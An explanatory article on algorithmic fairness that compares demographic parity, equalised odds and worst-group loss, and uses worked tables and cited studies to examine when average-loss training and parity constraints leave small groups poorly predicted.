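# Why demographic parity and equalised odds can leave underrepresented groups neglected in training

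## What demographic parity, equalised odds and per-group performance measure

Demographic parity and equalised odds are criteria for judging whether a machine-learning model treats groups of people fairly. Each compares how often the model makes a given prediction across groups. Auditors and researchers apply them to models that screen loan applicants, sort CVs, estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending or read medical scans. Researchers have recently applied them to language models too. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) builds both into the training of reward models, which score a language model's answers and so steer what it learns.

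Critics object that such a comparison can show no difference between groups even when the model predicts poorly for a small group. They add that ordinary training tends to produce this situation and that some training methods make it worse. They conclude that training should directly target how well the model predicts within each group. How far they are right depends on which criterion they mean, how the model learns, and what "neglected" means.

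### The four cells and the rates

A classifier uses facts about a person, such as income and credit history, to predict something unknown, such as whether the person will repay a loan. In the simplest case, the prediction is either positive or negative. The true answer is called the label. A bank that trains a classifier on old loans has their labels because it knows who repaid.

A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age band, that has been a basis for discrimination. People who share a value of it form a group. Leaving the attribute out of the data seldom hides it. As Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, many features that each correlate slightly with sex will together reveal it.

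Once the true labels are known, each person falls into one of the four cells of a confusion table. True positives (TP) are people the model correctly predicts positive, and false positives (FP) are people it wrongly predicts positive. True negatives (TN) are people it correctly predicts negative, and false negatives (FN) are people it wrongly predicts negative. The positive class can be the bad outcome, as in a model that predicts default, where a false positive is a creditworthy borrower whom the bank turns away.

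The rates that matter here, most of which Verma and Rubin (2018) set out in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, differ mainly in their denominators:

- **Base rate:** (TP + FN) / everyone in the group. This describes the people and their labels, whatever the model does.
- **Selection rate:** (TP + FP) / everyone in the group.
- **True positive rate (TPR):** TP / (TP + FN), the share of truly positive people whom the model finds.
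- **False positive rate (FPR):** FP / (FP + TN), the share of truly negative people whom it wrongly picks.
- **Precision:** TP / (TP + FP), the share of its positive predictions that are correct.
- **Accuracy:** (TP + TN) / everyone in the group.

Two identities connect them. Write p for a group's base rate. Then:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

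False positives raise the selection rate and lower the accuracy. Much of the case against demographic parity comes down to that change of sign.

### The criteria

For two groups A and B, the parity criteria are:

- **Demographic parity** (also "statistical parity"): selection rate(A) = selection rate(B).
- **Equal opportunity:** TPR(A) = TPR(B).
- **Equalised odds:** TPR(A) = TPR(B) and FPR(A) = FPR(B).
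- **Accuracy parity:** accuracy(A) = accuracy(B), which *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) words as equal error rates.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds as replacements for demographic parity, partly because demographic parity can rule out a perfect classifier. A perfect classifier selects exactly the truly positive people, so its selection rates equal the base rates, and it violates demographic parity if those rates differ between groups. It always satisfies equalised odds, because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group.

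Worst-group loss is a different kind of quantity. A loss is a number for how bad a prediction is. The simplest version counts 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one; training normally uses a smoother version that also depends on how confident the model was. Averaging within each group gives:

L(g) = sum of the losses over the members of group g / number of people in g

worst-group loss = the larger of L(A) and L(B)

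*Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (2021), a survey, classifies measures of this kind as "worst-off utility", and some algorithms train directly on worst-group loss. The parity criteria all compare one group's result with another's. Worst-group loss is the highest loss of any group, so it can be low when the groups are unequal or high when they are equal.

### One table, every measure

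Take a classifier tested on 900 people in group A and 100 in group B. Half of each group is truly positive.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 900 | 100 | |
| True positives | 405 | 30 | |
| False negatives | 45 | 20 | |
| False positives | 45 | 20 | |
| True negatives | 405 | 30 | |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
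| False positive rate | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Precision | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Loss (1 per error) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Demographic parity holds exactly, because the model picks half of each group. Equal opportunity fails by 30 percentage points. *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, measures equalised odds by the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, and by that measure it also fails by 30 points. Accuracy parity fails by the same margin, and the worst-group loss is 0.40. The average loss over all 1,000 people is 0.13, from 130 errors. This is close to group A's loss of 0.10 because A makes up nine-tenths of the people.

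If a rule that predicts positive for everybody replaces the model, selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate are all 100% in both groups, and accuracy is 50% in both. All four parity criteria, including accuracy parity, therefore hold, even though wrong predictions rise from 40 to 50 in group B and from 90 to 450 in group A. Of the measures above, only worst-group loss gets worse, rising from 0.40 to 0.50.

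The table also shows that equal opportunity and demographic parity are not equivalent when base rates match, contrary to what Verma and Rubin write. Here the base rates match and demographic parity holds, but the true positive rates are 30 points apart. The identity for the selection rate does imply that equalised odds and equal base rates together give demographic parity.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) shows that when base rates differ between groups, a classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds only by guessing at random. In the paper's invented example, a bank has 6,000 mortgage applicants from the experienced workforce, a third of whom repay on time, and 2,000 from the young workforce, a tenth of whom do. In each group, the classifier marks as eligible 30% of the people who will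 repay and 30% of those who won't. It meets both criteria but doesn't help the bank identify who will repay.

Verma and Rubin trained a logistic regression, a simple standard classifier, on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants and compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women. A positive prediction meant good credit. The model selected 81% of the men and 75% of the women, so it failed demographic parity. It correctly identified 86% of the creditworthy people in each group, which satisfies equal opportunity, but its false positive rates were 70% for men and 55% for women, so it failed equalised odds. Its accuracy was 68% for men and 71% for women, which Verma and Rubin treated as equal. If anything, the model was slightly less accurate for men, the group it selected more often.

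### Why "outcome-based" is a slippery label

Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds are often called outcome-based criteria. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (Card and Smith, 2020) explains that this is because checking them requires running the model on an actual dataset and looking at the results. Other fairness rules restrict the model in advance, for instance by forbidding it to use the sensitive attribute, and can be checked without any data. *MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) instead distinguishes outcome-oriented metrics, which concern what the model predicts, from procedural metrics, which concern how it reaches its predictions, such as whether it approves one applicant based on income and another based on postcode.

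"Outcome" can mean the decision a person receives or what later happens to them. Verma and Rubin list demographic parity under predicted outcomes, and equalised odds and accuracy parity together under predicted and actual outcomes. Du, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Deep Learning*, separate discrimination in outcomes from disparity in prediction quality. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) contrasts demographic parity with parity in model performance, and its example of the latter is an equal false negative rate, also called equal opportunity. Equalised odds also requires equal false negative rates, so on that usage it is already partly a performance criterion. The complaint that "outcome-based fairness ignores performance" therefore applies to demographic parity, but needs a separate argument to apply to equalised odds.

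The measures also differ in the data they need. Demographic parity requires only the predictions and each person's group, and Bargh and colleagues give this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. Equalised odds requires everyone's true label, including those of people the model turned down, and as Card and Smith note, a lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Accuracy parity and worst-group loss also require true labels, and all three measures inherit any flaws in those labels. Fairlearn's guide suggests that demographic parity may be the appropriate measure for data with known biases, and warns that equalised odds may mean little for such data.

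### Two senses of "neglected"

People who say that a model neglects a group may mean that the group is underserved or that it is underweighted.

A group is underserved when the same kind of model, trained on the same data, could predict it better without becoming much less accurate for anyone else. A gap in accuracy doesn't establish this. Some groups may be harder to predict from the available features, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that even the best possible classifier will generally have different error rates in groups with different base rates. There must be a better alternative that training did not select. Suppose that another setting of the model in the table would make 25 errors in group B instead of 40, and 108 in group A instead of 90. B's accuracy would rise from 60% to 75%, and A's would fall from 90% to 88%. If a two-point loss for A is small enough, which is a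 matter of judgement, the original setting underserves B. But total errors would rise from 130 to 133, so a procedure that minimises only the total will keep the original setting.

A group is underweighted when its samples have little influence on how training adjusts the model. For example, Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025) observe in *FairGRPO* that well-represented patients contribute more of the updates to models that diagnose from medical images. In a plain average over the 1,000 people above, group B has a tenth of the weight.

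A group can have little weight in training without being underserved. If the same pattern connects features to labels in groups A and B, whatever the model learns from A also works for B, so B's small weight does it no harm. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan similarly observe that more training data on one group benefits both equally when the two are alike in every way relevant to the task. A group can also have plenty of weight in training and still be underserved. The method that Hardt and colleagues propose for reaching equalised odds leaves training unchanged and adjusts the predictions afterwards, sometimes by randomising them. If the adjustment replaces good predictions for a group with random ones, the group does worse than it would have with the original predictions, and undoing the change would add no errors in any other group.

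### The argument in five steps

In these terms the critics' argument runs:

1. Demographic parity and equalised odds constrain how rates compare between groups. They do not set the level of performance in any group.
2. Average-loss training, which chooses the model with the lowest mean loss over all training samples, favours large groups.
3. Enforcing parity need not correct this.
4. Errors on a group can lower its weight in training still further.
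5. Training should therefore target per-group performance.

Demographic parity and equalised odds require certain rates to be equal across groups, but do not specify what those rates should be. For example, a rule that predicts positive for everybody satisfies both criteria. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that such constant rules satisfy equalised odds, yet they also write that equalised odds enforces that "the accuracy is equally high in all demographics", and Fairlearn's guide has almost the same sentence. Equalised odds does make accuracy equal across groups when their base rates match, but nothing in its definition requires that accuracy to be high.

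Du and colleagues say that a model trained to minimise average loss will fit the majority if it cannot fit everyone well at once. This may not happen if the model is flexible enough or the groups are similar enough. To illustrate the problem, they cite an older test of three systems that guessed gender from photographs, in which error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. They attribute such disparities mostly to thin data on some groups. The error rates alone show that there was a gap, but not how much of it a different training objective would have closed.

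A single counterexample is enough to establish the "need not correct" claim, and the table above provides one for demographic parity. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) makes the same objection, that equal shares of positive predictions do not guarantee equal accuracy when one group dominates the training set. To justify changing how people train models, though, critics need to show that parity often fails to help in practice.

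Whether errors lower a group's weight depends on the training rule. With the usual smooth losses, a badly wrong prediction changes the model more than a nearly right one, which is the opposite of what the critics fear. Their case rests on particular methods, such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same prompt. The "group" in its name is this set of answers, not a group of people. In the formula Dai and colleagues give, the score is the answer's reward minus the set's average reward, divided by the spread of rewards in the set. If every answer about a patient is wrong, every reward is zero, so every score is zero and that patient's case does nothing to improve the model.

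The final step is a recommendation, and it doesn't follow from the other four alone. It also assumes that training on per-group performance works without unacceptable trade-offs, and that performance is the right thing to care about. Someone who chose demographic parity because the labels reflect past prejudice will reject the second assumption, since a model that predicts those labels accurately for every group has also learned the prejudice.

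## How training on average loss treats a small group

The claim that average-loss training favours large groups rests partly on arithmetic. As Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) set out in *Representation Matters*, the average loss over a population is the sum of each group's loss times its share of the people:

average loss = share(A) × L(A) + share(B) × L(B)

Suppose group A supplies 95% of the training samples and group B 5%. A change to the model that lowers A's average loss by 0.01 and raises B's by 0.19 leaves the overall average unchanged, because 0.95 × 0.01 and 0.05 × 0.19 both equal 0.0095. If B's loss rises by only 0.18, the overall average falls, so the change improves the training objective. The break-even ratio of B's increase to A's decrease equals the ratio of A's share to B's, which is 19 to 1 here and was 9 to 1 for the 900 and 100 people in the earlier table.

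The rate at which training trades one group's loss against the other's doesn't matter if the same pattern links features to labels in both groups, because one model can then be best for both. Rolf and colleagues treat this as a special case in which any mix of training data works as well as any other.

So a small share of the training data harms a group only when the link between features and labels differs by group and the model either can't represent both links or has too few samples from the small group to learn its link.

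### One cut-off for two groups

A single cut-off on a score is the simplest model that can't represent both links. Suppose people in A are truly positive if they score above 5, and people in B if they score above 3. Suppose also that 40% of B and 10% of A score between 3 and 5, spread evenly across that range. The model is given the score but not the group.

With the cut-off at 5, the model is right about everyone in A and about 60% of B, so its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 60% = 98%. With the cut-off at 3, it is right about everyone in B and 90% of A, or 90.5% overall. Cut-offs in between also do worse than 5, because each step down adds more errors in A than it removes in B. Training therefore settles on 5, and about 40% of B are false negatives even though overall accuracy is 98%.

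The rule that training produces depends on how many people each group has in the region where the two rules give different results, not just on the size of each group. If only 2% of A scored between 3 and 5, a cut-off of 3 would get 1.9% of all people wrong and a cut-off of 5 would get 2% wrong, so training would produce B's rule even though B is only 5% of the data.

If 10% of A is in that region, the choice flips when B reaches a fifth of the training set. Below that point, adding or removing people from B does not change the choice.

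### Separate models and how much data they need

Telling the model which group each person belongs to sometimes fixes the problem. It works in the cut-off example because even a simple linear model (one that adds up weighted features) can then shift the cut-off for B. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) describes a case where it fails. The majority is positive when a feature is above zero, and the minority is positive when it is below zero. A separate linear rule for each group would make no errors, but the most accurate single linear rule is right about the whole majority and wrong about the whole minority. Adding group membership as an input doesn't help, because a linear rule gives the feature the same weight in both groups, and no such rule does better than 50% in both at once.

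Dwork and colleagues define the "cost of coupling" as the largest amount, over all possible populations, by which the best shared model's average loss exceeds that of the best separate models. They prove that it is at least 1/4 for linear regression, linear classifiers and decision trees of limited size. For linear classifiers, the proof uses four equally common kinds of people, who belong to group A or B and have a feature equal to 0 or 1. Members of A are positive when the feature is 1, and members of B are positive when it is 0. No straight line sorts all four kinds correctly, so at least a quarter of the predictions are wrong. The two groups are the same size in this proof, so the conflict comes from the limits of the model. When the groups differ in size, their shares of the population determine which one bears the errors.

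This is a worst case, and it shrinks as models become more flexible. A decision tree with no size limit can split on group membership first and then grow a separate rule for each group, so sharing a tree costs nothing. A large neural network can often represent both rules too. For such models the question becomes whether the small group has enough samples. Rolf and colleagues approximate a group's loss as

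L(g) ≈ a × (samples from g)^(−p) + b × (all samples)^(−q) + c

where a, b and c can differ by group. The first term falls only with the group's own data, the second falls with anybody's data, and c is a floor. In one case they can solve exactly, two groups share the effect of every feature but have different baselines. Estimating a group's baseline then adds error equal to the noise in the labels divided by the number of samples from that group. That is an extra 5% with 20 samples and 0.2% with 500.

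The formula also shows that fully separate models can backfire, because they lose the second term's benefit from other people's data. Dwork and colleagues tested this on 45 public datasets, using an arbitrary yes-or-no feature in place of a sensitive attribute. On some of them, one pooled model clearly beat separate models trained only on each group's own data. To avoid this loss, they keep the other group's samples in each model's training data but give them less weight.

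They also work out when a group has enough data to ignore outsiders. Let Δ be a limit on how differently the groups rank classifiers: if one classifier beats another by some margin in A, its margin in B is within Δ of that. The best guarantee comes from dropping the outsiders once the group's own samples number at least

(2 / Δ²) × ln(2 × number of candidate classifiers / δ)

where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, that is about 530 samples if Δ = 0.2 and 2,100 if Δ = 0.1. The more alike the groups are, the longer it pays to borrow.

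In *A Joint Fairness Model with Applications to Risk Predictions for Under-represented Populations*, Do, Nandi and colleagues (2021) propose a compromise between pooled and separate models that gives each group its own coefficients but penalises differences between them. In simulations with 500 people in one group and 200 in the other, pooled models became less accurate for both groups as the groups shared fewer predictive features. The joint model matched separate models when the groups shared few features and beat them for the smaller group when they shared many. Its advantage was greatest when the smaller group had 50 people, the smallest size tested.

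They then predicted deaths among 11,594 COVID-19 patients aged 50 and over in New York, of whom 8% were 85 or older. Here some links between features and outcome differed by age. A higher body mass index went with a higher risk of death in patients under 75, but this link weakened and even reversed in the oldest. Other links held across age bands. Dementia, for example, raised the risk at every age, but only 0.6% of the patients aged 50 to 64 had it, so a separate model for that band found no significant effect, while the joint model did. The joint model predicted better than separate models in every age band. It also beat the pooled model in the three older bands and roughly equalled it in the youngest. Some of that gain may come from the joint model also weighting the age bands equally and penalising gaps in equalised odds.

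Separate coefficients also raise problems outside statistics. Dwork and colleagues point out that using a different rule for each group is illegal in some places for some decisions, such as hiring, and that it is unclear how finely to divide people into groups.

Even someone who cares only about average loss has a reason to collect more data on small groups. Rolf and colleagues show that, under their formula with the same a and p for every group, the mix with the lowest average loss gives a small group more than its share of the population. If p = 1, a group that is 5% of the population should supply about 19% of the samples, because an extra sample reduces a group's loss more when the group has few samples.

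### Removing a group from the training data

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested how often a small share of the data harms a group in practice, using five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images. They removed 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of the disadvantaged group from the training and validation data, left the test data unchanged, and trained each model ten times on average loss with no fairness measures. Their main metric was the equal opportunity gap, the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's.

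A second experiment kept the whole group but relabelled some of its positive examples as negative, to imitate prejudiced records. The table gives the gaps for logistic regression on the tabular data and for neural networks on the images. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from the gap on the unaltered data.

| Dataset and prediction | Disadvantaged group | Untouched data | Group removed entirely | A fifth of its positives mislabelled |
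|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income over $50,000 | Women | 0.08 | 0.21* | 0.21* |
| Adult: income over $50,000 | Unmarried or divorced people | 0.36 | 0.29* | 0.43* |
| Compas: no reoffending | African-American defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Crime: low violent crime | Communities not classed as white | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Folktables: in employment | People not classed as white | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
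| German: good credit | People aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| NIH: disease on chest X-ray | Women | 0.01 | 0.06* | 0.09* |
| Fitzpatrick17k: skin tumour | People with the darkest skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16* |

In most rows, training without any members of the group barely changed the gap. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the fairness literature overemphasises underrepresentation in training data.

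The chest X-rays are an exception. Without women in training, the true positive rate fell from 44% to 39% for women and from 46% to 45% for men. Women supplied nearly half of the original images, so removing them also made the training set much smaller, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census, is a larger exception when split by sex. The true positive rate for women fell from 53% to 41% with logistic regression and from 54% to 34% with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. But with four-fifths of the women removed, the logistic regression's gap was still only 0.09. Training on the remaining women, who made up under a tenth of the training set, worked nearly as well as training on all of them.

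The equal opportunity gap for unmarried people narrowed when they were absent from the training data. A likely reason is that 45% of the married people in the data earned over $50,000 and only 7% of the unmarried did, so a model trained only on married people predicts high incomes more readily. Such a model would also have a higher false positive rate, which equal opportunity doesn't count. But the gap in balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, also narrowed, from 0.09 to 0.06. For skin images, the gap in balanced accuracy went from slightly in favour of people with the darkest skin (−0.01) to 0.03 against them, a significant change that the equal opportunity figures don't show.

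I would not read the flat rows as evidence that the groups were well served to begin with.

In the cut-off example, the cut-off stays at 5 and B's accuracy stays at 60% even when B is removed from the training data altogether. Removing a group would have no effect if a single rule fitted everybody, or if the model was already following the majority's rule. Telling these cases apart requires raising the group's share as well as lowering it.

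Mislabelling did far more damage than removing people from the data. Relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women in Adult as low earners widened the gap as much as removing every woman. When Ceccon and colleagues relabelled all of the group's positive examples as negative, the gap reached 0.55 for women in Adult and 0.48 for women in the chest X-rays.

The damage depended on proxies, features that together reveal the sensitive attribute. The researchers measured these by training a second model to guess the attribute and scoring it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adult, Crime and the chest X-rays all scored above 0.9 and had the widest gaps under full mislabelling. Compas scored 0.69, and its gap hardly changed, but only because the true positive rate fell for both groups, from 68% to 7% for African-American defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants. A model that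 can't tell two groups apart applies what it learns about one, including mistakes, to the other.

Ceccon and colleagues add that when a fifth of the positives are mislabelled, the group may be better off left out of training. The gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight rows, but most of those differences were well within the variation between runs. They also warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion, and suggest saving scarce, high-quality data on disadvantaged groups for testing models.

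### When a group's share of the data matters

Other experiments did find large effects. Rolf and colleagues held the size of the training set fixed and varied the mix of two groups from all of one to all of the other. One task was to classify photographs by whether the subject moves by air or by land, with animals and vehicles as the groups. Average loss rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the photographs. With images of skin lesions, it rose when patients aged 55 and over made up less than a fifth of the training set. The mix affected average loss less on book reviews, online-course records and the Adult dataset.

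Their fitted formulas match this pattern, although the estimates are imprecise. Nearly all of the improvement on the photographs came from a group's own samples, while the total number of samples mattered more for the three non-image datasets. Training on photographs of birds does little to help a model recognise aeroplanes, whereas training on one reader's reviews helps it interpret another's.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a way to predict which case applies. They also varied a group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total amount fixed, which avoids the ambiguity of only removing people. On chest X-rays, a model did equally well on older patients whether its training data contained only older patients or none. On skin lesions, a model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its training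 data included none from that source.

The distance between the model's internal representations of the groups, measured separately for positives and negatives, predicted the difference. If a model represents sick men and sick women almost identically, and healthy men and healthy women too, whatever it learns from one sex carries over to the other. Three common explanations did not predict the difference: how rare the group was in the original training data, how badly the model did on it at first, and how unbalanced the group's labels were.

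Alloula and colleagues prove a version of this. If, for each label, the two groups' representations differ by at most ε in total variation distance (0 for identical distributions, 1 for distributions that never overlap), then changing the mix of groups used to train the model's last layer can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. The bound does not imply that widely separated groups are sensitive to the mix, but in the experiments sensitivity did rise with separation, including when the researchers trained whole networks from scratch.

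They then applied the idea to two large models, each pre-trained on more than a million medical images. Balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing it by imaging procedure or camera view raised average group accuracy by two or three percentage points. This is evidence that demographic groups do not always need their own data, though it comes from a few medical tasks and broad categories. The mix of particular ethnic groups may still affect a model even if the mix of white and non-white patients does not.

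The source of the extra data also matters. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one hospital and then added patients from another. Raising an ethnic group's share of the training data had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy for that group. At one hospital, adding data from any other hospital improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but lowered it for patients recorded as "other". Adding data from hospitals where a group's patients resembled those at the original hospital didn't reliably help either. Each hospital had only 400 test patients, so the figures for its smaller groups are noisy.

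Tan and colleagues trace much of the problem to differences in outcome rates. If outcomes are more common among the added patients than among the group at the target hospital, the model predicts too many positives for that group. The gap between the share of a group that the model predicts positive and the share that is truly positive correlated closely with low accuracy. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, since a model that predicts 10 percentage points too many positives must be wrong about at least 10% of people. The gap is still useful because it identifies an error that adding data from other hospitals can make worse, and that developers can partly correct after training by recalibrating the model's predicted probabilities. Combining recalibration with added data gave the best results for groups.

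## How demographic parity can hold while a minority is poorly predicted

Fairlearn's guide quotes Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook for the standard example of how demographic parity can hide poor decisions about one group. A company hires at the same rate from two groups, but it chooses carefully from group A and carelessly from group B. More of its hires from B turn out unqualified, and their poor performance then counts against the whole group.

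Suppose 900 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and half of each group is qualified. The company judges 90% of A's applicants correctly, so it hires 405 qualified and 45 unqualified people. It hires 50 people from B by drawing names at random, which on average gives 25 who are qualified and 25 who aren't. Both selection rates are 50%, so demographic parity holds. Overall accuracy is 86%, but accuracy for B is only 50%. Among the people hired, 90% of those from A are qualified, compared with 50% of those from B. A manager who sees only these results may conclude that B's applicants are weaker, although the two groups were equally qualified.

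*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a malicious version, in which an employer deliberately picks unqualified members of a group to justify discriminating against it later. It also mentions a milder version, in which some firms, knowing that auditors will count their interviews with minority candidates, hold enough of them but take less care to invite the strongest candidates.

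Ignorance of a minority's habits can have the same effect. In another of their examples, the most talented students in a minority go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while the majority does the reverse. An organisation that knows only the majority's habits recruits from finance and so hires the minority's less talented students, even if it hires from both groups at equal rates.

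Average-loss training can make this mistake too. In an example from Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, a feature above zero means positive in the majority and negative in the minority. If half of each group lies above zero, the most accurate shared linear rule selects everyone above zero. This rule satisfies demographic parity exactly but is wrong about every member of the minority. A parity penalty would be zero here, so it would not push training towards a better rule.

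Examining how the model reaches its predictions doesn't necessarily reveal that it predicts a minority poorly. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so the effects cancel in the selection rate. His test can detect this by measuring how much each feature contributed to each prediction, then training a second model to guess people's groups from those contributions. But if the feature has the same distribution in both groups, the test would not flag the shared linear rule, which treats everyone identically.

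*Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) argues that maximising usefulness under parity removes some of the criterion's weaknesses. A company that wanted accuracy as well as parity would hire the best half of B's applicants, rather than draw names at random as the careless company does. This works only if the company can tell which of B's applicants are qualified, and a model that has little data on B, or is too simple, may be unable to.

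### When parity itself forces errors

Demographic parity rules out a perfect classifier when base rates differ, and Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, put a minimum on the errors it forces. They prove that under exact parity

error rate(A) + error rate(B) ≥ the difference between the two base rates

The proof uses the fact that a group's error rate is at least the distance between its selection rate and its base rate. Parity gives both groups the same selection rate, and the distances from that rate to the two base rates always add up to at least the distance between the base rates.

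This inequality doesn't settle which group bears the errors. Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024), in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, show that under certain conditions the smaller group bears nearly all of them. They study the classifier that makes the fewest errors overall while keeping its violation of demographic parity below a tolerance ε. Their theorem assumes that:

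- one group makes up more than half of the people, a share of 1/2 + δ;
- the features and the group together determine the label, so a perfect classifier exists;
- the classifier can be any function of the features and the group, and can randomise.

With no tolerance, the best classifier gives every group the majority's distribution of labels. For yes-or-no predictions, this means that it selects from every group at the majority's base rate. With a tolerance, each group g satisfies

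distance between selection rate(g) and the majority's base rate ≤ (1/2 + 1/(4δ)) × ε

For two groups, ε in this formula is twice the permitted gap in selection rates. If the majority is 80% of the people, then δ = 0.3 and the multiplier is about 1.33. Allowing a gap of 2 percentage points (ε = 0.04) therefore keeps every selection rate within about 5.3 points of the majority's base rate. If the majority is only 51%, the multiplier is 25.5 and the bound exceeds 100 points, so any selection rate satisfies it. These figures use the published bound, which is half the one in Lei and colleagues' first draft.

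The reasoning behind the theorem starts with exact parity, where total errors are lowest when the common selection rate equals the majority's base rate. At that rate, parity forces no errors on the majority. Moving the rate one point towards another group's base rate raises the majority's error rate by one point and lowers everyone else's by at most one point. Total errors rise because the majority is more than half of the people. A classifier can achieve the minimum if features determine labels, as the theorem assumes, because it can then identify everyone who is truly positive and make only the errors that parity requires. With a tolerance, the overall selection rate can differ from the majority's base rate by up to ε/(4δ), and any one group's rate can differ from the overall rate by a further ε/2.

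Take 1,000 people, of whom 800 are in A and 200 in B. In A, 60% are truly positive, and in B, 20% are. Without a constraint, the classifier makes no errors. Under exact parity, the fewest errors it can make depend on the common selection rate:

| Common selection rate | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 40% | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| 20% | 320 | 0 | 320 |

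Under demographic parity, the classifier makes the fewest total errors when it selects 60% of each group. It then selects 120 people from B, of whom only 40 are actually positive. It classifies everyone in A correctly but at most 60% of B, yet its overall accuracy is 92%. The constraint leaves B underserved in a strict sense, because removing it would correct 80 predictions in B without introducing any errors in A.

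Whether those errors hurt B depends on what a positive prediction means. If it means a job offer, 80 unqualified people in B get one and no qualified person is rejected. If it means police surveillance, the model wrongly singles out 80 people. Swapping the base rates reverses the direction of the errors. If 20% of A and 60% of B were qualified, both selection rates would be 20%, and the model would reject 80 of B's 120 qualified people.

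Google's *Fairness*, a lesson for developers, gives a similar example. A university has 20 places. Of its 80 majority applicants, 35 are qualified, and of its 20 minority applicants, 15 are. Demographic parity gives 16 places to the majority and 4 to the minority. Everyone admitted is qualified, but the university admits 46% of the qualified majority applicants and only 27% of the qualified minority applicants. Equal opportunity would give 14 places to the majority and 6 to the minority, which is 40% of the qualified applicants in each group.

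Lei and colleagues state that their findings do not apply to equalised odds. In the setting of their theorem, a perfect classifier exists and satisfies equalised odds, so that constraint forces no errors.

### What changes when labels are uncertain

Features rarely determine labels completely. For example, two loan applicants with identical records can differ in whether they repay. Lei and colleagues extend their theorem to such cases, but only if the same features are equally strong evidence for a label in every group. They couldn't check this condition in their experiments because the datasets had too many features. The theorem also concerns the number of wrong predictions, and they leave open whether it holds for the smoother losses that training normally uses.

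Other work drops the condition and finds a milder version of the same effect. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) shows that the most accurate classifier under demographic parity estimates each person's probability of being positive and then applies a different cut-off to each group. Without the constraint, both cut-offs are 1/2. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) gives the adjusted values:

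cut-off for a group = 1/2 ± t / (2 × the group's share of the people)

The sign is plus for the group the classifier would otherwise select more often and minus for the other, and t is just large enough to satisfy the constraint. If group A makes up 80% of the population, group B makes up 20% and t = 0.08, A's cut-off rises from 0.50 to 0.55, while B's falls four times as far, from 0.50 to 0.30.

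The model now makes extra errors in both groups. It rejects some people in A who are slightly more likely than not to be positive, and it selects people in B who have only a 30% chance of being positive. The common selection rate is between the two original rates instead of at the majority's. The number of extra errors in each group also depends on how many of its members lie between the old and new cut-offs.

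Lei and colleagues' theorem is the extreme case of this formula, in which every probability is 0 or 1. Raising A's cut-off from 0.50 to 0.60 then changes nobody's prediction. B's cut-off falls to 0 when A's reaches 0.625, so B starts receiving wrong predictions before A does.

### What happened in experiments

Lei and colleagues tested whether trained models follow this pattern. They resampled Compas and Adult so that one group made up 80% of both the training and the test data. The minority was white defendants in Compas and women in Adult. In these tests, a positive prediction in Compas means reoffending. The table compares a neural network trained on average loss with one trained with a parity penalty. The penalty uses kernel density estimation (KDE), which smooths the gap in selection rates so that training can reduce it gradually.

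| Dataset and training | Majority selected | Minority selected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compas, average loss | 54.0% | 25.3% | 68.0% |
| Compas, parity penalty | 53.7% | 51.0% | 66.8% |
| Adult, average loss | 26.0% | 7.7% | 85.1% |
| Adult, parity penalty | 25.0% | 22.7% | 83.2% |

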